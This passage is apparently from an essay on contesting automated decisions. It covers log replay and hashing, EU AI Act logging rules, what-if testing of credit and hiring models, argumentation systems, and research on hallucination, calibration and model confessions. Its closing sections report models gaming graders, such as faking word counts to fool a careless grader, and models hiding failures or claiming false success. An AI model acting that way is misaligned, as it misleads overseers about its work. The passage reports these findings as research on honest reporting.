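Engineers can remove the batching effect. When Thinking Machines Lab made the order of addition independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. But the change slowed a test of 1,000 requests to a smaller model from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, an open-source program for running models, and making it work with random sampling as well. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes LLM-42,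 an approach with less overhead. It guarantees repeatable output only for the requests that need it, so the overhead grows with their share of the traffic. A shop could use exact repeatability for refund decisions and not for questions about opening hours.

None of this helps once the model is no longer available. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that a provider may change the model behind a name without telling anyone. OpenAI lets customers set a seed and returns a "system fingerprint" with each answer, which helps them notice such changes. If the fingerprint has changed, a reviewer can tell that the rerun isn't a fair test, but the fingerprint can't restore the old model. A deployer that runs an open model on its own machines can keep a copy of the model file, but one that rents a model depends on how long the provider keeps it available.

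According to Hydari and Iqbal, an exact replay requires the same model file, software, input, settings and position in the sequence of random numbers, and calculations that round in the same way. For an agent, the replay must also use the stored tool results. If the software looks up the coat again in December, it will get the delivery date and approve the refund, and the shop might wrongly conclude that the agent had worked all along.

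A successful replay confirms that the system produced the refusal from those inputs, which matters if someone suspects a forged record, but it doesn't show that the refusal was correct. In most disputes the stored input and output are enough. A reviewer can count the 27 days from 9 March to 5 April without rerunning the system. An inexact rerun can still be informative if the reviewer repeats it. If the agent refuses in 61 of 100 runs on the same stored input and escalates in the other 39, the customer's refusal was partly luck, and the shop has a problem that no single replay would have revealed.

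### Making later edits detectable

When one side of a dispute keeps the record, the other side needs reasons to trust it. In the Horizon litigation, the High Court found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. According to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, AI agents raise the same problem, because ordinary software logs capture their steps well enough but a regulator may ask six months later for proof that nobody has altered the logs.

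The usual solution is hashing. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file to match a given code. To protect a whole log, the software includes each record's code in the calculation of the next:

code₂ = hash(code₁ + record 2)

If somebody edits record 2 of a 500-record log to hide the blank delivery date, the code for that record and the 498 codes after it will no longer match.

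The shop could still cheat by editing the record and recalculating all the later codes. To prevent this, it has to regularly give the latest code to a party it doesn't control, such as an auditor or a public timestamping service. It could also print the code for the customer's record in her refusal message. The code reveals nothing useful by itself, but if the shop produces a record in December, anyone can hash it and check whether the result matches the code she received in April.

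Hashing protects a record only from the moment the software creates it. If the agent recorded a false date, the chain preserves the error. Hashing can't reveal a decision the software never logged, although numbering decisions consecutively makes gaps easier to notice. Hashes can also identify matching inputs, a use mentioned on tianpan.co. If the software always arranges inputs in the same order before hashing them, identical inputs get identical hashes. A reviewer could then look for customers whose inputs matched but whose outcomes differed.

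### The AI Act's logging duties

The AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, but for those listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit-scoring software, the requirement starts only in December 2027. A shop's refund agent isn't on the list, so the requirement doesn't cover the coat customer's case.

The European Commission's *Article 12* text requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of it in use, but the text does not list helping a person contest a decision as a purpose.

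The article lists required log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Someone wrongly stopped after a match could use all of these to challenge it. The article has no such list for systems that screen job applicants, so a rejected applicant can't rely on it for the same records.

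The usefulness of the other logs will depend on how providers interpret the three purposes. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends giving every dataset a unique identifier and logging each use of the model so that the provider can identify inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. A provider that followed this advice would store much of the information needed to challenge an output. But a provider that logged only errors and monthly averages might argue that these were enough to monitor its system.

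Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep whatever logs they control for a period that is "appropriate" to what the system is for. That period can't be shorter than six months unless another law says so. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires (European Commission, *Article 26*; artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 19).

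### A complaint after eight months

Suppose an employer's screening software rejects a job applicant on 10 January 2028. In September she learns that the employer interviewed someone with the same qualifications, and she complains on the 10th, eight months after the rejection. If the employer keeps logs for only six months, it deleted hers on 10 July.

She can still ask for an explanation under Article 86, which sets no deadline, but the employer can no longer check how the software processed her CV, including whether it missed a page or misread a date. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the system's technical documentation for ten years, so the employer could get a good account of how the software works in general long after losing the evidence of what it did in her case.

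It is less clear whether the deletion was lawful. Six months is a minimum, and the applicant could argue that an "appropriate" period for hiring software has to cover the time in which rejected applicants can bring claims. The employer could answer that Article 12 is about monitoring, and that data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. No court has had to decide this, because the duties don't apply yet. The applicant's argument seems stronger on the wording, since there would be little reason to mention an appropriate period if six months were always enough. The GDPR also allows organisations to keep data they need for legal claims, which weakens the employer's argument about data protection. datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, calls the six months a "legal baseline" for retention schedules, which seems right.

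The coat customer's eight months end on 5 December 2026. The AI Act sets no minimum retention period for the shop, but in England she would have six years to sue for breach of contract. tianpan.co suggests keeping records of high-risk decisions for three to seven years. Either organisation could sensibly keep the decision record for as long as someone can bring a claim, delete the bulkier trace sooner, and stop all deletion for a case as soon as a complaint arrives.

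If the employer rents the screening software, the logs may sit on the provider's servers and disappear when the contract ends. Flux Point Studios, a software company, warns that relying on the vendor's logs is risky because a system often outlasts the contract for it. The employer should agree with the provider at the start how long the provider will keep the logs and in what form it will hand them over.

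### Privacy, storage and access

Complete records also endanger the people they are meant to protect. A benefits claimant's conversation with an agency's chatbot may mention her illness, debts and children, and anyone who steals the log gets all of it. The shop can reduce the risk by replacing names with codes and keeping the key elsewhere, since none of the objections in the refund table depends on the customer's name. This doesn't work for every dispute. If the job applicant suspects that the software marked her down for a foreign-sounding name, the name is evidence, so the employer has to keep it in the input exactly as the model received it.

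Deletion requests also conflict with hash chains, because removing a record breaks the chain. The shop can avoid this by chaining only the codes and storing the personal data separately, so that it can delete the customer's data and leave her code in place. It should also add a random string to each record before hashing it, and delete the string along with the data. Otherwise, someone could recover short entries by hashing likely guesses until one matched.

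The cost of storage is a weaker excuse for not keeping records. If the record of each decision takes up 50 kilobytes, an agency that makes a million decisions a year produces 50 gigabytes of records, which cost about a dollar a month to store at a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte. Long agent traces with screenshots might take up 20 megabytes each, or 20,000 gigabytes in all, and cost about $400 a month. Monitoring services with instant search of recent logs charge far more, so it makes sense to move older records to cheaper storage.

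Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) give the applicant no right to see the logs, and the GDPR entitles her to a copy of her personal data but not necessarily to the tool calls, thresholds or reviewer's actions. If only the engineers who built a system can open its records, they choose what a reviewer sees, even though the mistake in question may be theirs. The shop could write the decision record in language its complaints staff can follow, give them direct read access, and log every time anyone opens or exports it. The customer would still have to trust that the shop had checked the right records.

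## What evidence to give the person who objects

To get the bank's refusal reversed, the loan applicant needs evidence that the bank was wrong about her, and she is unlikely to find it in the logs. Many scholars have hoped that explanation software would provide it. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the standard explanation methods can't provide it by themselves, and they propose other evidence that can show the decision was wrong.

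In their argument, a refusal is normatively incorrect if the applicant would have repaid, and epistemically incorrect if her true details put her chance of repaying above the bank's threshold. An applicant who shows that the refusal was incorrect in either sense is only asking the bank to follow its own policy. That should help her in a negotiation, which is how most such disputes end.

### Errors somewhere nearby

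A counterfactual explanation describes a similar application that would have had the opposite result. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) runs many slightly altered applications through the model and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula shows roughly which details raised or lowered the estimate. An Anchor is a rule, such as "debt above 45% of income", and the model almost always gives the same decision to similar applicants who meet it.

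An applicant can object when one of these explanations conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on German credit data and found that it refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't make anyone a safer borrower, so the model must be wrong about something. This example is extreme, though, because the researchers chose, from all the refusals, the one that the smallest change would reverse, and they had let the model overfit so badly that it was less accurate than approving everyone.

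Even a conflict like this doesn't show that the refusal was wrong, because perhaps the bank should have refused both amounts. An invented example, slightly adapted from the paper, shows how that can happen. Suppose each applicant has a score between 0 and 1 that equals her true chance of repaying, and the bank lends to anyone whose chance is above 0.5. For scores below 0.5, the bank's model estimates twice the true chance.

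| Applicant | True chance | Model's estimate | Bank's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person who objects | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Her counterfactual | 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | Refuse |

She could fairly argue that two such similar people should get the same decision, but the correct decision for both is a refusal. The model's mistake was approving the person in the second row, and the bank would still turn her down after correcting it.

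LIME can mislead in the same way. For scores above 0.5, the model in this example wrongly gives lower estimates as scores rise, and LIME would show this. But an applicant who scores 0.60 still gets an estimate of 0.80, and the bank is right to approve her.

Common sense can also be wrong. A lender may have to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently however similar they are, and a very high income can be a bad sign if it comes from volatile self-employment. So at best the applicant learns from these methods that the model makes an error somewhere near her case. Almost every model does, and the bank can admit it without changing her result. The finding is more useful to the engineers who maintain the model.

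### When equally good models disagree

A bank's model is usually one of many that would have worked about as well. Someone chose its type and settings, and its training was partly random. If the bank retrained it with a different random seed, the new model might be just as accurate overall but decide some cases differently. When equally accurate models disagree about the same person, this is called predictive multiplicity.

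Suppose the bank trains 20 such models, and 7 approve the applicant while 13 reject her. Under the bank's policy only one decision about her is correct, though nobody knows which. If it is approval, 13 models are wrong, and if it is rejection, 7 are wrong. Either way, at least 7 of the 20 are wrong about her:

bound = min(share approving, share rejecting) = min(0.35, 0.65) = 0.35

Freiesleben and colleagues prove a theorem that turns this into a probability. If the bank in effect drew its model at random from all those its selection process could have produced, the model had at least a 35% chance of getting her case wrong. The theorem assumes that the bank has no good reason to think its own model better than the others and that her details on file are correct. The bank also has to pick the comparison models at random and without looking at her case, since otherwise it could choose models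 that give the same answer as its own.

The 0.35 describes the bank's way of choosing a model, before anyone knows what the chosen model will decide, so the theorem doesn't support reading it as the chance that her refusal is wrong. If rejection is the correct decision, the seven models that approve her are wrong. Even a bound of zero wouldn't show that the bank decided correctly, because 20 models trained on the same faulty data can all make the same mistake.

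The bound can even be lowest when her case is strongest. If 19 of the 20 models approve her and the bank happened to use the one that doesn't, the bound is only 0.05, although she has a very good reason to object. She should therefore see how the models split and which side the bank's model was on.

Twenty models is also a small sample. If 7 of 20 approve, the share among all the models the bank could have trained might plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 59%. Small samples tend to understate the bound too. If the possible models divide evenly, the true bound is 0.5, but samples of 20 would give about 0.41 on average.

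The bank should report the models' estimates as well as their decisions. If its threshold is 80% and all 20 models put her chance of repaying between 78% and 82%, she is a borderline case. If their estimates run from 40% to 95%, the bank knows very little about her, perhaps because it has lent to few people like her. It then has a much better reason to ask a person to look at her file.

The paper treats multiplicity as one kind of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. A split of 13 to 7 against her seems too weak for that. It should be enough to get her a review, but the reviewer will need other evidence to decide the case.

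### Facts the bank got wrong and facts it never had

She has a more direct argument if the bank used wrong data. Suppose the closed loan accounts for 8 of the 46 percentage points. Without it her figure is 38%, below the bank's limit of 40%, and the software approves her. The bank can hardly reply that its software might be wrong about the corrected figure, because it relied on the same software to refuse her. If the closed loan accounts for only 4 points, her figure falls to 42%, and correcting the bank's mistake doesn't get her the loan.

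To find out which situation she is in, she needs to see the data the bank used and run the system on a corrected version. Freiesleben and colleagues use the term what-if access for permission to submit altered inputs to a system and see whether its output changes. Seeing the data matters just as much, because the mistake may be in something she never supplied, such as a court record that belongs to someone with the same name. Huang and Grote make a similar point about a mortgage applicant whose recorded debt ratio is wrong. A counterfactual explanation would expose the mistake only if it mentioned debt, so the bank would do better to ask the applicant whether its records are right.

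She may also have relevant facts that the system didn't use. A student whose essay software flags as cheating can produce early drafts and the document's version history. The loan applicant might have signed a contract for a better-paid job, in which case the refusal could be correct on the details the bank asked for but incorrect once the bank considers the contract. Presenting such facts is often the closest anyone can get to showing that a decision was normatively wrong. Weighing them is hard to automate, since a model with no input for job contracts can't calculate how much one should change the estimate, and she and the bank have to argue about it.

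The paper supports this with a theorem that better information does not, on average, make decisions wrong more often, provided each estimate is as good as the evidence allows. The proof treats wrong approvals and wrong refusals as equally bad, so it works only for a threshold of 50%. Suppose a bank lends only to applicants who seem more than 80% likely to repay, and all its applicants seem 85% likely. It approves everyone and is wrong about 15% of them. New evidence then shows that half of them are 95% likely to repay and the other half 75%. The bank now refuses the second half, most of whom would have repaid, and is wrong about 40% of applicants overall.

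The bank still gains from the new evidence, because a threshold of 80% treats a bad loan as four times as costly as a missed good one. But the example shows that letting both sides introduce new facts could produce more wrong refusals. The paper's recommendation avoids this because it gives the applicant the right to submit evidence.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that European law may already entitle people to all this, because Article 22 of the GDPR lets them express their point of view and because an explanation could include what-if access and the degree of multiplicity. That reading is generous, since the EU court's 2025 ruling on the Austrian credit check required an explanation of the procedure, which a company can give without letting anyone test its system.

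### When a counterfactual is enough

Freiesleben and colleagues set discrimination aside because other researchers already study it, but Huang and Grote put it first. Counterfactual explanations work best for discrimination. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, an employer's model rejects Kenji. It would have accepted him with one more year of experience, and also if he had been white. The second fact is a good reason for a review even if the model is accurate, because the employer isn't allowed to use race. Kenji can understand it without training, and the employer can produce it easily without revealing how the model works.

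Both facts about Kenji are true, so an employer could tell him only about the year of experience. Software that searches for the smallest change might do the same without anyone intending it. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on either fact, because there is no sensible way to measure whether a year of experience is a smaller change than a different race.

Checking one characteristic at a time can also miss discrimination. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept a white man with the same CV. With six protected characteristics, and only one alternative for each, there are 63 combinations of changes to test.

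In cases that don't involve discrimination, the applicant usually has to add knowledge of her own. The paper gives the example of a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for a patient, Yaojun, because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much of it. The counterfactual shows him which pattern the model relied on, and he knows from his diagnosis that it doesn't fit him. But thalassaemia can also cause anaemia and fatigue, so the prediction could be right even if he refutes the model's reason for it.

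Huang and Grote conclude that the person affected should choose what to test and should get several attempts, with help from a case worker. They discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests. Behm knew about his condition but may not have realised that it affected his test results. A case worker who had seen similar rejections could have suggested checking whether it had. Huang and Grote leave open how much an organisation should have to spend on case workers, but they warn against treating counterfactual explanations alone as a cheap solution.

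### Fifty tests of the system

Stewart proposes a detailed procedure for this kind of access. It would apply whenever an algorithm played a material part in a decision against someone, even if a human made the final choice. The person would have 30 days to request access and could then submit up to 50 altered versions of their application. For each one, the system would return a score, a confidence interval and a percentile rank, but nothing about its internal workings. The organisation would have to run the tests on the version of the model that made the decision. If it hadn't kept that version, the presumption would favour the applicant.

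Any of four results would give grounds for an appeal:

- A change that ought to be irrelevant reverses the outcome.
- Such a change moves the person's rank by more than 15 percentile points.
- The person's rank is within 10 points of the cut-off and the change moves it by more than 5.
- At least three changes affect the score in a way that fits a known pattern of discrimination, such as lower scores for words associated with age.

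The organisation would then have to justify the difference to an independent adjudicator. Stewart illustrates this with an invented applicant, Maria, who is 58 and applies for a senior engineering job. The employer's software gives her 0.42, and she needs 0.60. She runs four tests:

| Maria's change | New score | Reaches 0.60? |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation year from 1991 to 2011 | 0.71 | Yes |
| "Maria Gonzalez" to "Michael Gordon" | 0.58 | No |
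| "25 years enterprise" to "extensive full-stack" | 0.64 | Yes |
| "J2EE, SOAP" to "Spring Boot, REST" | 0.69 | Yes |

The graduation year is her best evidence. The employer could say that someone who graduated in 2011 is a different candidate with less experience, but it would then have to explain why less experience earns a higher score. Deleting the year would be a cleaner test. Changing her name doesn't raise her score to 0.60, though it might move her rank by more than 15 points. It also changes her apparent sex and ethnicity together, so she would need two more tests to separate their effects.

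The last two rows are weaker. Spring Boot and REST are newer than J2EE and SOAP, and an employer may have good reasons to want them. "Full-stack" also describes different work from "enterprise". Stewart accepts that people will disagree about which changes should be irrelevant. Regulators would publish a minimum list for each field after consultation, and an adjudicator would settle the rest.

Maria should also resubmit her original application a few times, because some systems give identical applications slightly different scores. Stewart puts this variation at 2 to 5 percentile points, based on informal tests, and sets the 15-point threshold well above it. But if 5% of harmless changes crossed one of the thresholds by chance, someone who tried 50 of them would have a 92% chance of finding at least one that did. The adjudicator therefore needs to see every test Maria ran, including the ones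 that changed nothing.

### Gaming the tests

Applicants could use the tests to learn what to lie about. Stewart replies that 50 queries cover less than 1% of the possibilities in a system with 10 to 50 inputs. This makes it hard to copy the whole model, but a dishonest applicant doesn't need to. By halving the range each time, she could find an income cut-off anywhere between £0 and £128,000 to the nearest £1,000 in seven queries. The lender can protect itself better by checking her payslips, but an employer that takes CVs on trust is more exposed to such lies.

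If a hundred applicants each ran 50 queries, they could pool 5,000 results. Stewart proposes watching for coordinated patterns and limiting each person to 10 queries a month across all their applications. Taken literally, that limit would spread Maria's 50 tests over five months, so a regulator would have to change one of the numbers. The paper describes its query limit and thresholds as starting points and reports no trial with real applicants.

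Stewart also points out that American testers have sent landlords paired applications since 1968 to detect housing discrimination, without causing widespread cheating. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a landlord's yes or no reveals much less than a numerical score. In fraud detection, where even a little information could help a criminal, licensed representatives would run the tests on the person's behalf. Huang and Grote warn that repeated queries can leak private information from the model, which is another reason to limit them. They add that people who are already well off may be the best at exploiting what they learn.

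Companies could cheat more effectively than applicants. Their software could recognise the standard tests and give them all similar scores while still discriminating against real applicants, much as some carmakers' software recognised emissions tests. To catch this, regulators would run unannounced tests with unfamiliar changes, and companies would have to log whether their systems handled tests differently from real applications. Maria can't do much about it herself. She can check that her unaltered application still scores about 0.42, but a company that cheats would probably reproduce that score.

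### Arguments that a user can attack

People with what-if access can only infer from the outside what a system is doing. Researchers in computational argumentation instead build systems whose outputs follow from a visible set of arguments, so users can dispute a particular argument. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a lender that counts employment as continuous only if the applicant has taken no career breaks. Someone who took parental leave could challenge that rule, and the lender could add an exception. This is a position paper that leaves the evidence to later work.

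Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, built such a system for checking facts. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a strength between 0 and 1, and a fixed formula combines them. In their example, the claim is that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The argument in favour, that the works were controversial, has a strength of 0.85. The argument against, that precise records aren't available, has 0.70. If the claim itself starts at a neutral 0.5, the formula gives:

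0.5 + (1 − 0.5) × (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.575

This is above 0.5, so the system answers "true". (The paper's own illustration shows 0.75, which the formula gives only if the claim starts at about 0.71.)

A user might object that a controversial book isn't necessarily a banned one. Suppose she adds this as an attack on the first argument, with a strength of 0.6. That argument falls to 0.85 − (0.85 × 0.6) = 0.34, which makes the argument against the claim the stronger one:

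0.5 − 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.34) = 0.32

The answer changes to "false", and she can see exactly why. If she gave the same objection to an ordinary chatbot, she couldn't predict what it would do.

Freedman and colleagues tested the method on three sets of claims, one of them drawn from medical questions. It was about as accurate as asking the model directly or having it reason step by step. Its advantage is therefore that users can reliably correct its answers. But the formula doesn't distinguish good objections from bad ones, so a user who gives a false argument a high strength can overturn a correct answer. The visible arguments also don't explain why the language model rated one of them 0.85. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a public web tool where readers can try the method on yes-or-no questions.

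In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) start from the result a user wants and calculate how much weight each link between arguments would need to produce it. On randomly generated networks that resembled film recommenders, their method produced the target result every time. But they had set each target in the middle of the range the network could reach, and they didn't test the method with users.

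Changing the weights can't always produce the result a person wants. In the paper's film example, a user wants to lower a rating from 0.827 to 0.3, but the published figures imply that no weights could take it below about 0.78. Working backwards from the desired result also suits films better than loans. A bank could look for weights that would approve the applicant, but finding them wouldn't show that she ought to get the loan.

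In the fact-checking system, a correction affects only one answer. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes ArgEval, a system in which corrections carry over to later cases. ArgEval reads clinical guidelines and builds a shared set of arguments for and against each treatment for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. One argument against a treatment applies only if the tumour involves a part of the brain that controls an essential function, such as speech, or if the patient scores below 50 on a scale of everyday functioning. A doctor who corrects that argument while disputing one recommendation also changes the system's reasoning about every later patient who meets those conditions.

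ArgEval was competitive with a reasoning model while using a fraction of the computation. In a case study, a correction made after a single case substantially improved its results. A mistaken correction would spread just as widely, so a hospital using such a system would have to decide which doctors could change the shared arguments and who would check their changes.

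## Making models state their doubts and report their errors

Someone who disputes a loan decision may get to test the bank's system, but a student who asks a chatbot about financial aid has only its answer. She could challenge that answer more easily if the model stated how confident it was, cited a source she could open, or reported that it had taken a shortcut. The model could also decline to answer, which would at least send her to the financial aid office. All of this requires the model to report its weak points accurately, which the usual ways of testing models discourage.

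### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

Some of these errors start in pretraining, when a model learns from a large collection of text. A model can learn grammar because it follows patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from their name. The paper's theory predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong right after pretraining.

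Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know. But developers compare models on tests that usually give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. On these tests, a guess scores higher on average than "I don't know", even if it has only a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

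Their remedy is to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. If its chance of being right is p, then on average an answer earns:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper's text gives 2, but its formula gives 3.)

| Chance of being right | Average score, no penalty | Average score, 3-point penalty | Best choice with the penalty |
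|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 − 1.20 = −0.60 | "I don't know" |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | Answer |

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. One leaves the other 40 blank, and the second guesses and gets 10 of them right. Under the usual scoring, which doesn't penalize wrong answers, the guesser wins 70 to 60. With a penalty of three points per wrong answer, the guesser loses 90 points for its 30 errors and scores −20, while the cautious model still has 60.

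They argue that a separate test for made-up answers won't change much while the main tests keep rewarding guesses. They want the main tests to state the threshold in their instructions. They repeated the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in Nature in April 2026.

### Models that ignore the threshold

Stating the rule gives a model a reason to decline to answer, but the model may not follow the rule. In the Nature version, "I don't know" earns t points, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, which leads to the same cut-off. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, reports that the four frontier models in that study declined more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than a model that never answers. A model scores that low only if the share of its answers that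 are right is below t. At the 0.75 threshold, the models were supposed to answer only when more than 75% sure, but less than 75% of the answers they gave were right.

Moon ran similar tests on twelve versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the threshold at 0.75, they declined 20% of questions on average. Adding one line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised that to 91%. With that line, however, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made almost no difference, so the 91% rate alone is poor evidence that the models were cautious. Without the line, the models declined slightly less often at the higher threshold, and one model made inconsistent decisions on up to 40% of questions, such as declining at 0.5 but answering at 0.9.

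To test whether the models didn't know their own chances, Moon supplied the chance, so that a model had only to compare, say, 70% with the threshold. The average score was 0.037 on a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

Larger models do better, though they don't always respond to the incentives they should. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that both the stated threshold and the model's own confidence affected whether a model answered. In *I-CALM* (2026), GPT-5 mini answered obscure factual questions under different announced payoffs, and about 42% of its answers were wrong. A hundredfold increase in the penalty for a wrong answer hardly changed that rate, while the same increase in the reward for abstaining cut it to 28.5%.

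A deployer can apply the threshold itself instead of relying on the model to obey it. Moon asked each model in a fresh chat whether its answer was correct, measured the probability it gave to "correct", and adjusted these probabilities using questions with known answers. Software then released an answer only if its adjusted probability was above the threshold, so a higher threshold could never let more answers through. At a threshold of 0.5, this filter clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction. But when Moon adjusted the probabilities using one set of trivia questions and tested the filter on another, it did worse than the instruction at a threshold of 0.75. A benefits agency would therefore need to adjust its filter using the questions its own claimants ask.

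### Whether stated confidence means anything

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. If it attaches "80% sure" to a hundred answers, about eighty should be correct.

Calibration alone doesn't show the student which answers to challenge. A model that is right 70% of the time and labels every answer "70% sure" is perfectly calibrated, but she needs the stated confidence to be lower on the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

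*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends publishing a model's score alongside how often it declined to answer and a measure that rewards honest confidence. One such measure is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. If a model is right 60% of the time on some type of question but states 90% confidence, its average score is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. If it states 60%, the average is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. This is the lowest average it can get by stating the same confidence each time, so exaggerating would make its average score worse.

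The small models in Moon's study were poorly calibrated, and training them on which of two answers is preferable made this worse. On multiple-choice questions, their overconfidence (the average probability of the chosen option minus the share of right answers) grew by 9 percentage points after that training. Their stated confidence also had little to do with whether they answered a question. They answered only about 6 points more often when it was above the threshold than when it was below. Larger models in products may well do better, but a deployer should check stated confidence against answers known to be right or wrong before showing users a percentage. The percentage may also change as soon as a user objects, even if the objection is weak.

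### Sources that don't support the claim

A citation lets the student check an answer without trusting the model's confidence. If the chatbot tells her that applications close on 1 March and links to the university's page, she can open the page. But the page may give last year's deadline or the deadline for a different grant, or the sentence that matters may have no link.

Liu, Zhang and Liang found in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) that citations in four AI search products fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and that about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they were attached to. In a larger test by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 18 countries judged answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems,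 such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers.

Both tests predate today's models, so the rates have probably changed. But a link alone still isn't evidence that the claim is right, and a long list of links can make an answer look more thoroughly checked than it is. A chatbot could save the student some work by quoting the exact sentence it relied on. Software can confirm that the sentence is on the page. She would still have to judge whether it supports the claim, but that takes a few seconds, and she wouldn't have to search through a long document.

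### Training a model to confess

Stated confidence and citations help readers catch factual errors. They help less when a model has ignored an instruction or faked part of a task, because the finished work can look fine.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way of training models to report when they have broken instructions or were unsure. After answering, the model receives a system message with a request for a confession. It then lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. During training, a second model scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

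In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled each sentence with the right number without making the counts match, so that a careless grader would accept them. In its confession it marked the requirement as not met and pointed out that the first sentence didn't seem to have 12 words. (It has 11.)

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the chance that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4%. As OpenAI words it, this figure covers all responses, including those where the model had nothing to confess, so the share of violations that went unreported would be higher. If the model broke its instructions in 40% of the tests, for example, it would have failed to confess 11% of its violations.

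The most encouraging result came from an experiment with a deliberately weak grader. The model learned to fool the grader in its main answers, and its true accuracy fell. The same grader scored the confessions, but they became more accurate during training. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is easier than inventing a story that holds together. The experiments were small, and the company calls the work a proof of concept.

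Almost all the missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. If a model gives the student the wrong deadline without detecting the error, it won't confess, so she still needs the source to check the date.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a small add-on to the model to report honestly. The add-on stays off while the model does its main work, so training it can't change how the model does the task. The paper also describes earlier work in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions became more likely to admit to hidden goals too.

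### Errors that go unreported

When developers don't train for honest reporting, whether a model admits failure can depend on luck. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used a puzzle in which a model has to combine four numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 (3 × 5 + 7 + 2). A computer can check every answer, so there is no dispute about which attempts failed.

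The researchers first taught a small model to admit its failures, then trained it 20 separate times with a reward only for solving puzzles. The 20 resulting models were about equally good at the puzzles, solving between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In another test, the researchers restarted training ten times from the same halfway point, changing only the random choices that came afterwards, and the resulting models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures. Even changing how the computer rounded numbers during training could greatly affect this share.

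The model didn't mention some failures, and in others it presented a wrong answer as correct. These false claims of success made up 9% to 28% of failures in the 20 main runs, and 2% to 59% in runs of a larger model with 7 billion parameters. Feng and colleagues can't tell whether a model that didn't report an error had detected it.

These results come from small models solving puzzles, and a large developer probably tests honesty more carefully. Still, a buyer who compares two models by accuracy would not learn that one hides failures the other would report. The researchers made reporting more consistent by penalising the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour on failed attempts, though this made the small models worse at the puzzles. A control experiment suggests why training has to target reporting directly. When training left the use of a polite phrase open, models used it anywhere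 from never to 90% of the time, but when a marker in the question showed whether to use it, 19 of 20 models followed the marker perfectly to the end of training.

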